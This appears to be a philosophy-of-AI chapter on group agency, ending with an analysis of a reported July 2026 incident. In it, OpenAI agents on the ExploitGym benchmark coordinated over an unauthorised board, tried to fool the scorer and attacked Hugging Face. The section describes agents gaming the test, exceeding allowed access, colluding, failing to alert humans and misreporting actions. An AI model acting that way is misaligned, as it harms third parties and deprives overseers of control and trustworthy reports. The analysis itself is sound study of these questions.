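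### When a group is an agent

A group agent is a collective that is itself an agent, over and above its members. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, quotes this definition from List and Pettit's 2011 book *Group Agency*. Like any other agent, the group needs goals, representations of its surroundings, and the ability to act on both.

The book uses the impossibility theorem to argue that such a group must have "a mind of its own". An agent needs judgments it can act on, and it can't both shut a valve and leave it open. If a group settles every question by asking its members that question, its judgments may contradict each other. It therefore has to reach some judgments in another way, and these may differ from what its members think.

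The group's judgments still depend entirely on what the members contribute, a relation philosophers call supervenience. The group's attitudes can't change unless something changes among the members. But the members' conclusions alone don't determine the group's conclusion. Suppose all three robots deny the leak and accept the other two conditions. They all still conclude that the valve should stay open, as in the table, but this time the vote on the conditions also leaves it open.

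This argument shows what a group agent's judgments must be like, but not that every group with such judgments is an agent, since a few electrical relays could count the robots' votes and shut the valve.

Pettit also requires an agent to have what he calls purposive flexibility. A sunflower reliably turns towards the sun, but he doesn't count it as an agent because it copes with so little variation. He does count a robot that sets fallen bottles upright whatever their size, shape and position. The valve system is much closer to the sunflower, since it can only answer three fixed questions and then shut a valve or leave it open.

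### People on a beach and robots with one plan

Purposive flexibility also separates a group agent from people who merely act together. In Pettit's example, people on a beach see a child in danger in the water. Each wants to save the child, none can or will do it alone, and all can see that a human chain would work. They form one and rescue the child. This is a joint action, and they may well share an intention, but they haven't formed a new agent.

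To see why, Pettit imagines that the same people have a life raft, or that they are out hiking when the child gets into trouble on a crumbling cliff. Nothing about the group determines what it would do in these cases, so we could only guess what plan such helpful individuals would come up with. They have a plan for the original rescue, but no "plan for making plans". A company or a church, by contrast, has procedures for deciding what to do when circumstances change, and these continue to work when members leave.

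The same reasoning applies to robots given a common plan. Ten robots could each store the plan and carry out their parts perfectly without forming an eleventh agent. The thousand Kilobots all store the shape they have to build, but if it no longer fitted on the table, their organisation would give them no way to choose a different one. TS-Swarm is more flexible because it can find whichever task order the draw has set, but it can't decide what to do if a booth disappears.

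Tambe's helicopter companies do better on this test than one might expect of partners who merely share an intention. Their rules for replacing a lost pilot or abandoning a mission apply to many different missions, so they have at least part of a plan for making plans. But they lack a procedure that could give the company a judgment its pilots don't hold.

A group can get a single set of judgments more easily by appointing a spokesperson whose word counts as the group's. Pettit takes this model from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, but warns that the resulting agent might just be the spokesperson, with other people pursuing his aims. The warning applies to the table team, in which one robot's planner decides everything, but it applies less well to Zhu's groups because their organisation survives the loss of the robot in charge.

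Pettit also holds that people can form a group agent only if they intentionally go along with what the group requires of them. They may do so unwillingly, like workers who take a job to avoid starvation. But he doesn't apply this condition to ants and bees, whose colonies pursue goals in varying circumstances although no insect has any choice about its part. Robots that follow built-in rules are more like bees than employees in this respect, so if they form a group agent, none of them need have agreed to join.

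### Groups as nothing more than their members

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig thinks we can make sense of talk about group action without supposing that there are group agents. When we say that some people lifted a boat together, we mean that each of them contributed to a single lifting of the boat. "The robots shut the valve" works the same way, since each robot's votes contributed to the result.

"The group judged that the valve should be shut" is harder to treat this way, because no robot made that judgment. A follower of Ludwig could reply that the sentence is shorthand for a longer description of nine votes and a rule for combining them. The discursive dilemma doesn't rule out this reply, because it shows only that the group's judgment can differ from what most members think.

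In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that if we can't explain a collective's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one. Economists, for example, explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents, and scholars of international relations did the same with the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War. Dennett's intentional stance uses a similar test, but Dennett holds that agency consists in being successfully predictable in this way, while List treats successful prediction only as evidence of agency.

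This defence doesn't work for the valve system, because nine votes and a rule explain everything the system does without adding a fourth agent to the three robots. The defence is more convincing for a company with thousands of employees who come and go, because nobody could write out the longer description. Even then, it is an empirical question whether treating a voting body as one agent is useful, and researchers can test this in simulations.

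Spiegel rejects group agents altogether. She draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who explains human morality by early humans' need to cooperate to survive. When they hunted an antelope together, each hunter shared the common goal and knew his own and his partners' roles. Chimpanzees that hunt monkeys seem to coordinate their movements while each tries to get the meat for itself. Spiegel argues that neither case requires us to add a group to the list of things that exist. There are only individuals who synchronise their intentions and at least share the wish to belong to the group.

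She replies to the argument from explanation by saying that a convenient description doesn't prove that the thing it describes exists. She compares group agents with the laws of thermodynamics, which are simpler to use than statistical mechanics but reduce to it. This comparison helps her less than it seems to, because a gas still has a temperature even though we can explain that temperature by the motion of its particles. A group agent could likewise depend entirely on its members and still exist.

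Spiegel also thinks that List and Pettit bring in a group mind exactly where the members' judgments don't combine consistently. We could instead conclude that these individuals had failed to form a group, or that they tacitly accept whatever the procedure produces. She is right that a theorem about voting can't prove the existence of minds. But accepting a result is different from believing it. A judge can accept that her colleagues have outvoted her and still think they are wrong. So if the robots accept the voting rule, it still produces a judgment that none of them holds, in favour of shutting the valve.

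Spiegel's last objection concerns responsibility. American regulators fined Facebook about five billion dollars over privacy violations, including the Cambridge Analytica scandal. She worries that such a fine may hurt employees and investors who knew nothing, while the people who made the decisions escape scrutiny. This is a better reason to investigate those people than to deny that the company is an agent, since a company can be an agent and still be a poor target for a fine. List and Pettit agree that individuals can be responsible alongside the group.

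It is also unclear how Spiegel's account would apply to robots. The valve robots don't wish to belong to a group, and an engineer connected them. If they are synchronised at all, it is because of her intentions, so she may also have made their decision.

### Did the engineer decide?

List thinks group agents and artificial intelligence raise much the same questions. Both involve agents that are not human beings but can pursue goals and change the world. He regards group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, in which people and procedures take the place of electronic hardware. The valve system combines the two, because it has a group's voting procedure and electronic members.

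List denies that a designer is automatically responsible for everything an autonomous machine does. Parents help make their children who they are, but we don't usually hold them responsible for what those children do as adults. People can be responsible for a machine's actions because they knowingly operate it, authorise its use as owners or regulators, or design it. But List argues that these people's shares of responsibility may add up to less than we would assign to a person who had done the same thing.

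As he acknowledges, the impossibility theorem doesn't support this part of his argument, because it concerns a group and its members, not a machine and its designer. He thinks he doesn't need a theorem here, because a designer only causes a machine to be the way it is. A group's judgments, by contrast, consist of nothing beyond its members' contributions and the way the group combines them, so someone has to show that they don't reduce to the members' own judgments.

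The comparison with parents is not convincing for the valve. Three robots that each answer three yes-or-no questions can produce only 512 combinations of votes. In 42 of these, the rule shuts the valve although most of the robots conclude that it should stay open, including six in which all three robots conclude this. The engineer could have listed these cases before installing the system. She didn't know which one would occur, but she decided in advance what would happen in each. A machine that learns its own rules from experience is more like a grown-up child, though List doubts that unpredictability alone excuses its manufacturer.

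### Moral agency and high-stakes systems

A machine can be an agent, and the people behind it not fully responsible for what it does, without the machine being responsible either. When a hurricane does enormous damage and no one is to blame, we don't blame the hurricane. List therefore asks whether the machine meets the usual conditions for responsibility, knowledge and control, and whether it is a moral agent, meaning that it can judge whether its choices are right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgments.

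He adds this last condition to those for ordinary agency. An animal can have goals and pursue them intelligently without being able to consider whether it ought to. The valve system can't consider this either, since none of its three questions is about right and wrong.

List thinks some companies meet all three conditions. They have ethics committees and compliance departments, and outsiders can challenge their decisions with moral reasons and receive reasons in return. He illustrates why this matters with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts didn't hold anyone responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. If the company had counted as a responsible agent, it could have answered for its procedures as a whole.

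List argues that a machine could in principle meet the same conditions, because nothing about electronic hardware rules it out. Engineers could program moral constraints into it or train it on examples of good decisions. They can more easily check in advance that a machine will follow explicit constraints, but writing down all the constraints that matter is very hard. Training may capture human moral judgment better, but it makes the machine harder to check. Hakli and Mäkelä reject List's claim even in principle. They think neither robots nor collectives can be morally responsible, in the case of robots partly because of their history.

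He calls the paper exploratory and argues only that such machines "might" qualify as responsible agents. In 2021, he thought existing machines did not yet qualify. Chatbots have since become much better at discussing moral objections, but a moral agent must also act differently when an objection is sound.

He is more definite about regulation, arguing that an autonomous system should be allowed to make high-stakes decisions, such as those in medicine, finance or war, only if it is fit to be held responsible or if legal representatives take on full responsibility for it. Money or insurance would have to back this responsibility so that somebody can pay compensation. Where building a moral agent is unrealistic, he suggests strict liability, which makes owners or operators pay for any harm even if they were not at fault. He wants to prevent companies from handing risky decisions to a machine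 and then claiming that "the algorithm did it".

Strict liability still leaves the moral responsibility gap open, as Radanliev's account of delegation does for Talos, but it would settle who pays for the damage. If the vote shuts off the water and the tank bursts, the plant's owner owes compensation, even if the engineer tested the system carefully and no robot thought the valve should be shut.

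## Actors, critics and voters: testing when many agents can be modelled as one

We can explain the valve robots' decision without a fourth agent, but the best way to predict what a larger group does may be to treat it as one agent. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a mathematical test for this in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. A group passes if a simpler model with one rational agent predicts what the group does, even after somebody changes the group's parts or their circumstances.

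This is Dennett's intentional stance applied to a group, but it also requires the predictions to still hold when conditions change. Otherwise they could be right by luck. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. Someone who thought the rock wanted to stop the water would predict the flow correctly until a plumber fitted a wider pipe.

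### Agents made of other agents

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit asks the same question informally in a conversation with the AI model Claude. Corporations consist of departments and states of citizens, and it can be useful to treat both the whole and its parts as agents. Kulveit calls the whole a superagent and the parts subagents. He admits he has no satisfactory answer to what distinguishes a superagent from "a bunch of agents hanging out together". In practice, he asks whether treating the group as an agent works.

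Kulveit thinks that AI safety needs a mathematical theory of such systems, as the study of conflict once needed game theory. He thinks the theory should describe the group and its members as the same kind of object. A theory in which agents vote to produce a contract doesn't do this, because a contract isn't an agent. The theory should also represent goals and cover real situations, such as a superagent gaining agency at its subagents' expense.

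A reader's review of Kulveit's post offers a toy model in which two agents can each show an intention while the pair shows none. Each agent chooses heads, tails or a coin flip, and a choice shows an intention only if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the single best option. If both agents flip, each flip can show an intention, because an agent that wants to avoid a match has reason to flip if it believes the other would copy any definite choice. But no goal makes two flips the single best option for the pair, because some definite result would always be at least as good.

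*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) is a later attempt at a theory that works at every level. It also divides individuals into subagents, such as a person's drives to eat, sleep and play. A person can agree with a group's aims overall while their drive to eat conflicts with the group's productivity.

### Causal games

Jørgensen and colleagues build their test on causal games, which Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. A causal game is a diagram that shows which agent makes each decision, what each decision affects and what each agent wants.

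Kenton and colleagues use the example of a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It can run left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. If the mouse runs right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it runs left, the probability is 0.30.

A second layer of the diagram contains the rules behind these events: how slippery the ice is, where the cheese tends to be, and the mouse's policy. Suppose an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten. Once a mouse that wants cheese has learned this, it will start running left. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects.

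A thermostat is not an agent by this definition, since it would keep switching on a heater that somebody had converted to cool the room. But the thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently if they had known about the conversion. Similarly, a program that has finished learning usually isn't an agent, though the process that trained it is. TS-Swarm seems to fit this pattern. While it is learning, a different draw would change its task order, but it can't adapt once the guardians have confirmed their numbers.

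### Two routes to one prediction

The other ingredient is causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple model can stand in for a detailed one. One model of a town's traffic might follow every car, while another gives only the number of cars on each road. To predict the effect of closing a lane, a planner could close it in the detailed model, simulate every car and count the cars on each road. Or she could translate the closure into a lower capacity for that road and run the simple model. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, require the two methods always to give the same result.

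Jørgensen and colleagues extend this to models that contain agents. In simplified notation, their condition is

*P*<sub>*y*</sub>(*τ*(*V*)) = *P′*<sub>*ω*(*y*)</sub>(*V′*)

Here *V* stands for the events in the detailed model and *V′* for those in the simple one. The function *τ* translates events, and *ω* translates an intervention *y*, a change somebody makes to the detailed model. On the left, we intervene on the members and translate the result upwards. On the right, we translate the intervention first and let the single agent respond. The probabilities must match for every intervention that has a translation, and when nobody intervenes. If the members could settle into several patterns, the simple model must allow the same ones.

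This meets Kulveit's demand that the group and its members be the same kind of object, since both models represent an agent as a policy that responds rationally to a goal. Few real groups will satisfy the condition exactly, but *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes how to use the gap between the two routes to measure how far a simple model is from being valid.

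### An actor and a critic

Many learning programs consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor maximizes the critic's prediction, whatever the true reward is. The critic minimizes the squared difference between its prediction and the actual reward. Higher reward does not in itself improve the critic's score, which would be perfect if the reward and its prediction were always zero.

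Suppose such a program controls a delivery robot, which can take a short route through a crowded lobby or a long one through a corridor. It arrives on time 30 per cent of the time by the short route and 80 per cent by the long one. It receives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 if it is on time and 0.1 if it is late. The best prediction for each route is the probability of a reward:

- Short route: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34
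- Long route: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The actor therefore takes the long route, as would a single agent that wanted the reward. The two models also agree after interventions on the building or the reward:

| Intervention | Reward probability, short route | Reward probability, long route | Actor's choice | Single agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.74 | long | long |
| Boxes in the corridor cut on-time arrivals there to 20% | 0.34 | 0.26 | short | short |
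| The programmer swaps the rewards for early and late arrival | 0.66 | 0.26 | short | short |

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the choices agree for all such probabilities. The pair behaves as one agent that aims at the reward. Neither member has this goal, much as List and Pettit's groups can hold a judgment that no member holds. But the programmer already had the goal in mind when she defined the reward.

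The result solves a puzzle about AI safety. Researchers use causal diagrams to find out what an AI system has an incentive to influence. Kenton and colleagues report that the researcher Paul Christiano noticed that an apparently reasonable diagram of these programs, with the critic as the only agent, wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the world or its reward. They proposed a coarser diagram with a single agent, in which the incentive appears. Jørgensen and colleagues supply the missing argument that this diagram is valid.

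Their proof assumes that the critic is right about both routes, even though its error depends only on the route the actor takes. If the critic predicts 0.34 for the short route and 0 for the long one, the actor takes the short route. The critic's prediction for that route is correct, and neither can do better by changing alone. The pair could then miss the long route forever, even though it is better. A real program avoids this by sometimes trying the other route.

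The match also depends on which interventions can be translated into the simple model. If a hacker made the critic predict 0.95 for the short route, the actor would take it, while a single agent that wanted the reward would still take the long one. The simple model has no critic, so the hack has no translation and the difference doesn't count as a failure. The actor and critic are therefore one agent with respect to changes in the building and the reward, but not with respect to every possible change.

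### Two robots with the same goal

Jørgensen and colleagues show that a pair with the same goal can fail the test, even though a pair with different goals can pass it. In a robot version of their example, two robots have to leave a room through the same door. Each gets 2 points if both use the wide door, 1 point if both use the narrow door, and nothing if they choose different doors.

A single agent that controlled both robots would always choose the wide door. But if each robot expects the other to choose the narrow door, neither gains by switching alone, so the two can settle on the worse option. The single-agent model doesn't allow this outcome, so it isn't a valid abstraction.

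The robots would pass if each assumed that the other would adapt to its choice, because both would then pick the wide door. Communication could also help. A leader in Tambe's STEAM system could propose the wide door and wait for the other robot to confirm. So whether two agents act as one depends on how they reason about each other as well as on what they want.

### Five countries and a thousand citizens

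Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's benefit is

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *q* is the country's own pollution, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from person to person. Citizens gain from some pollution at home but suffer from pollution everywhere. An intervention, such as a tax or a campaign, lowers *a* for some of them.

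In the detailed model, every citizen is a player, and the result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The simple model has five players, the countries, each with a formula of the same form. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in countries' goals, then tested it on 500 new interventions.

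They compared three voting rules. Suppose three citizens prefer pollution levels of 2, 3 and 10, and each citizen's loss is the square of the difference between the actual level and the one they prefer.

- **Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG):** citizens report their preferences, and the country picks the level with the greatest total benefit, which here is 5. A system of payments makes it worthwhile to report honestly.
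- **Median voting:** the middle preference wins, so the level is 3.
- **Random dictator:** the country draws a citizen by lot and does what that person wants, so the level is 2, 3 or 10.

If a campaign persuades the third citizen to want 7 instead of 10, the VCG level falls to 4 and the median stays at 3. The effect under a random dictator depends on who wins the draw.

The baseline in the simulation was a forecast that interventions would change nothing. The errors below are averages over the test interventions, summed over the five countries:

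| | VCG | Median | Random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline error | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| Error with countries as agents | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| Reduction in error | 95.0% | 88.6% | −9.3% |

The researchers knew in advance that countries would pass under VCG, because the citizens' formulas add up to a formula of the same form. The remaining error of 0.062 therefore comes from estimating the translation, and the 95.0 per cent result is mainly a check that the method works. The median result is more informative because it is not guaranteed in this way. The country model's errors were between 0.021 and 0.035 across all five countries, compared with 0.131 to 0.479 for the baseline.

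Even so, this is weak evidence that the countries act as agents. A forecast of no change is easy to beat when taxes do change pollution, and the researchers didn't compare the country model with one that predicts pollution without giving countries goals. The country model is also very flexible. Once its estimate of how strongly each country responds to world pollution is fixed, any five pollution levels will fit some set of goals. Countries that followed a pointless but regular rule could also pass if the network learned the rule. A stricter test would make each country's goal depend only on its own citizens, then check whether the model predicts how countries react to one another.

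The random dictator result mainly shows that a model with one fixed goal per country can't predict a lottery, not that these countries fail to act as agents. After each draw, five dictators pursue five consistent goals and the outcome is an equilibrium between them. In that sense there are always five agents, but their goals change between draws. The network is given the intervention but not the winners of the draw, so its single forecast for each country will often be wrong. The researchers also had to use the citizens' average for each country's response to world pollution, because their usual estimate would have been biased.

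Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they preferred simplicity to realism. For example, they call VCG voting unrealistic.

### When a group can't be an agent

Under Jørgensen and colleagues' basic definition, anything is an agent if constant goals are allowed. For example, if a rock values all outcomes equally, whatever it does is the best it can do. They point out that this description avoids false predictions only because it doesn't really predict anything. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two sets of circumstances.

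This requirement excludes the rock but doesn't entirely solve the problem. A riverbed changes how it carries water when the pattern of rainfall changes, so with a constant goal it would still count as a non-trivial agent. To exclude such cases, the goal must rule out some of the things the system might do.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a part of the simple model can't be a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold:

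1. Every possible intervention in the simple model corresponds to one in the detailed model.
2. The members behind that part have fixed policies, which stay the same whatever happens to the rest of the system.
3. The translation keeps different inputs to the group distinct.

If every member has a fixed policy, the group always responds to a given input in the same way, so the simple model will show no change of policy. The valve robots meet the second condition. They would go on voting as before even if a plumber rearranged the pipes so that shutting the valve emptied the tank. If the other two conditions also hold, no non-trivial agent can emerge from their votes. But the engineer would rewrite the rule, so she and the robots together might qualify, as the thermostat and its designers do.

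The third condition rules out cases where a system only appears to adapt. Suppose a system always shuts the valve for a leak and opens it for a fire, but the simple model records both as "alarm". If leaks become rare and fires common, the system's response to an alarm seems to change, although its rule is the same.

Such proofs might help with safety. In AI debate, language models argue against each other to expose errors, which may not work if the debaters secretly pursue a common goal. A proof that they can't form a collective agent would be reassuring. But this proposition, like the rest of the theory, assumes that the agents have settled on fixed policies. Debaters still in training keep adjusting to each other, and may cycle repeatedly through the same policies.

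### Prediction, understanding and blame

Corver (2025), in *Explaining collective agency*, objects to treating a group as a black box whose inner workings an interpreter can ignore. He argues that what the members believe and intend should be the main evidence for what the group intends. Jørgensen and colleagues do consider the inner workings to some extent, since their test involves changing the parts, but they judge the single-agent model only by its predictions. The delivery robot example supports Corver's view. From the outside, the robot seems to want the reward, and only someone who knows what the actor maximizes would expect it to follow a hacked critic.

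Other researchers test for properties other than goal-directed behaviour. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) measures synergy in groups of language-model agents, roughly the information that members carry together but not separately. This can show whether the members' contributions complement one another, but it doesn't identify a goal. *A Matter of Time* (2026) sets a stricter test, which requires a collective agent to regenerate the structures that sustain it and have its own standard of viability. Neither the delivery robot's program nor the simulated countries come close to meeting this test.

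Passing the test doesn't make a group blameworthy either. In *Agency as difference-making*, Himmelreich (2015) argues that groups and artificial systems may be agents in the sense that responsibility requires, and that responsibility also requires causation. Even on this permissive view, blame requires the usual knowledge and control. Suppose boxes block the corridor, so the delivery robot switches to the lobby and injures a visitor. The actor and critic can't weigh the visitor's safety against being on time. But the programmer could have used the single-agent model to predict the switch, so it is harder for her to claim that the injury was nobody's fault.

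## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The AI industry uses "agent" for a language model that works on a task by itself, running commands and reading the results, whether or not the model has goals or intentions.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of these agents, each with its own task and each supposedly cut off from the others. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

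Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the people in charge of them wanted neither the plan nor the result. TS-Swarm also worked out the order of its tasks itself, but its designers wanted it to.

### A test that many agents couldn't pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to use one specified flaw in a program to obtain a piece of data called a flag. According to the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any other approach. But the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw, so some agents had impossible tasks. These were usually the agents that started looking for ways to cheat.

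Within hours, agents on the board worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. They had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would check their records and disqualify them if they simply submitted the flags. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer, but OpenAI wasn't running this check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags.

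Dennett's intentional stance works well here. A single false belief explains why hundreds of agents kept working on a problem they had already solved.

### Coordinators, owners and vetoes

The agent that opened the board on 8 July had concluded that its task was impossible and was asking for ideas. About ten hours later, a new agent introduced itself. It had the same task and a much larger computing budget, so the first agent sent over its notes. The new agent took over and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes "a sprawling hierarchy" under a "new boss".

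METR's figures suggest that the agents were organised more loosely. While the successor was active, it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with the successor. The successor also wasn't one of the main coordinators of the attack. The founder had suggested looking for Hugging Face credentials. An agent called 38148c found some on 10 July, and the next morning it discovered a first way in. Other agents then took over the coordination.

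The agents' stated common aim was to make cheating look legitimate, and the successor divided up the work. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of one line of research. When that line looked promising, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined in. The agents had no common plan for the attack until it was under way, and none of them had drawn up the whole plan beforehand. But any of them could read the board to find out what the others were doing, which the robots in TS-Swarm can't do.

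Agents specialised in different "lanes" of the attack. They developed rules for shared resources, under which an agent could own a resource, put a hold on it or veto an action. In one team, a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to write there. It looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. The owner later thanked it. The rules worked less well in another case, where an agent gave others only about 40 seconds to veto a riskier proposal before going ahead.

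Some agents also did what a joint commitment requires. One agent that had lost its access to Hugging Face considered saying nothing, but then reported the loss on the board. However, METR relied on AI models to find and summarise these examples, and warns that the models may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were.

### Refusals

METR reports that one agent refused to take part because it judged another agent's activity on Hugging Face to be malicious. A second agent continued with the attack but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third had gained access to an email account and asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a restricted dataset. Another agent, 38148c, which had found the credentials and the first way in, vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the third agent obeyed.

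Most agents that recognised a problem carried on. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some reported problems to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

### How METR inferred a motive

The models write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 transcripts that included this reasoning. METR had AI models examine the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked, and label the reason or reasons each agent expressed.

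| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

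When assigning each agent one main reason, the models chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60 per cent and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored rather than steal answers. In July, Fortune (2026) had described them as looking for answers. The two accounts overlap, since 89 of the 100 agents showed an interest in solutions or records, and METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

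The agents' behavior also supports METR's conclusion. The successor sent agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs in the test. When they found none, it seemed to give up the attack, as we would expect if its goal was a higher score and not Hugging Face's data. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have stopped running.

METR had no time to check the labels in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, assigned them, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. At least 96 transcripts also contain actions that agents deliberately misreported, apparently as small tests. METR found no sign that agents had manipulated their written reasoning, but even sincere reasoning can leave out what drives behaviour.

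METR also depended on OpenAI, which supplied the data and could redact the report. Commenters on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected that the investigation was not truly independent. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report indicates.

These problems make the exact percentages unreliable. They cast less doubt on the general finding, because most of the work on the board before the attack was also about fooling the scorer.

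### Individual, group or training

The simplest explanation is that each agent individually wanted to pass its own test, believed that a scorer stood in the way, and thought Hugging Face might hold useful information.

This doesn't explain why some agents gave up their own chances of success. Some agents tried to recruit others that were poisoned or had little budget left for experiments that would probably make the recruits fail. One agent that still had a very large budget was reluctant, then decided: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another promised to run such an experiment and tried to delay it by two hours, then concluded that fairness and the benefit to others required it to keep its word, though METR isn't certain that it ran the experiment.

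An agent can sacrifice itself for a group without the group having a motive of its own, as people do for their families. List and Pettit's argument for group agents relies on groups holding judgments that their members don't, whereas nearly all of these agents wanted what the group was trying to get. The board had part of what Pettit calls a "plan for making plans", since its rules allowed agents to take over from one another and settle some conflicts. But a veto only stops an action, and the board had no procedure for deciding what the group believed. The causal test of Jørgensen and colleagues could provide better evidence. For example, researchers could tell the agents that nobody will check their records, then see whether a single-agent model predicts how the whole board reacts.

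Training helps explain why so many agents had the same motives. OpenAI (2026) says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it trained the main model for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. Part of this training took place while agents had access to an earlier unauthorised message board. GPT-5.6 Sol ran about 10 per cent of the agents in METR's search for users of the July board, but only about 5 per cent of those in the attack. This could mean the main model's training made its agents more willing to join, though METR doesn't compare the two models in this way, and the two models' agents may have started at different times.

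Explaining where a motive came from doesn't change whose motive it is. A strict upbringing may explain a woman's ambition, but the ambition is hers, not her parents'. METR treats these as separate questions too. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask what "motives" drove such incidents and how training and deployment produced them. The scope METR agreed with OpenAI left out how the behaviour arose in training.

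### One agent many times over, or many agents who agree

About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on the same model, but each run had its own task, memory and budget. They may have been one agent present hundreds of times, as a song can play in many rooms at once, rather than hundreds of separate agents.

Several facts support this view. Agents often understood messages that seem too cryptic to make sense by themselves, and METR suggests that this was because they ran on the same or similar models. Agents also came up with the same ideas independently. Two set up message boards within about five hours, and two invented personal mailboxes in much the same way. Self-sacrifice is less surprising on this view, since an agent that fails so that hundreds of its copies can pass might not count that as a loss. OpenAI's response also fits, because the company shut down the model without separating the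 agents that attacked from those that didn't.

The other view is that they were many agents who agreed on most things. The founder and its successor had the same task and were as alike as agents on the board could be, yet the successor chose a name to distinguish itself, asked for the founder's notes and thanked it for them. Their priorities also differed, as the successor paid little attention to the search for Hugging Face credentials that the founder had started.

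Other agents had conflicting interests. One proposed an experiment that could reveal how the scorer worked but might make an agent fail its task. Others had already taken that risk when the agent that proposed it removed its own version, minutes before submitting its task, to avoid failing. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could verify the sender.

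Memory alone doesn't clearly separate an agent from its copies. Technical resets sometimes erased part of an agent's memory, and one agent later found messages it had written but didn't remember sending. A message from a copy would have been just as unfamiliar. If the forgotten messages were still its own, an agent is more than what it remembers. But the agent kept the same task, budget and name through the reset, and it didn't share all of these with its copies.

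The single-agent view is more convincing for dispositions than for intentions. How readily an agent cheats or helps its peers depends largely on the model, so copies of a model share these dispositions. An intention, in Bratman's sense, is a commitment, and the agent that promised to sacrifice itself had made one that its copies had not. The copies also don't form a single agent in the way that Mathews's connected robots do, because what one copy learned could reach the others only through the board. The board also connected them with agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so whatever unity the group had didn't require a shared model.

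Researchers could test how much the shared model matters by replacing half the agents with another company's model. If agents then helped only copies of their own model, sharing a model would matter to them, though they might be favouring their copies as people favour relatives. A more revealing test would be to tell one copy privately that helping the others will make it fail. A single agent would accept that loss whenever the other copies gained more. Separate agents would be more likely to hold back, as some did in July, but if they were altruistic enough they would act just as a single agent would, and the test wouldn't distinguish them. METR couldn't run tests like these on the main model because OpenAI had already deactivated it.

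### Who answered for the attack

On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face reported an attack by an unknown intruder, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. In a later statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". In its technical report, OpenAI calls those actions unintended but admits that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

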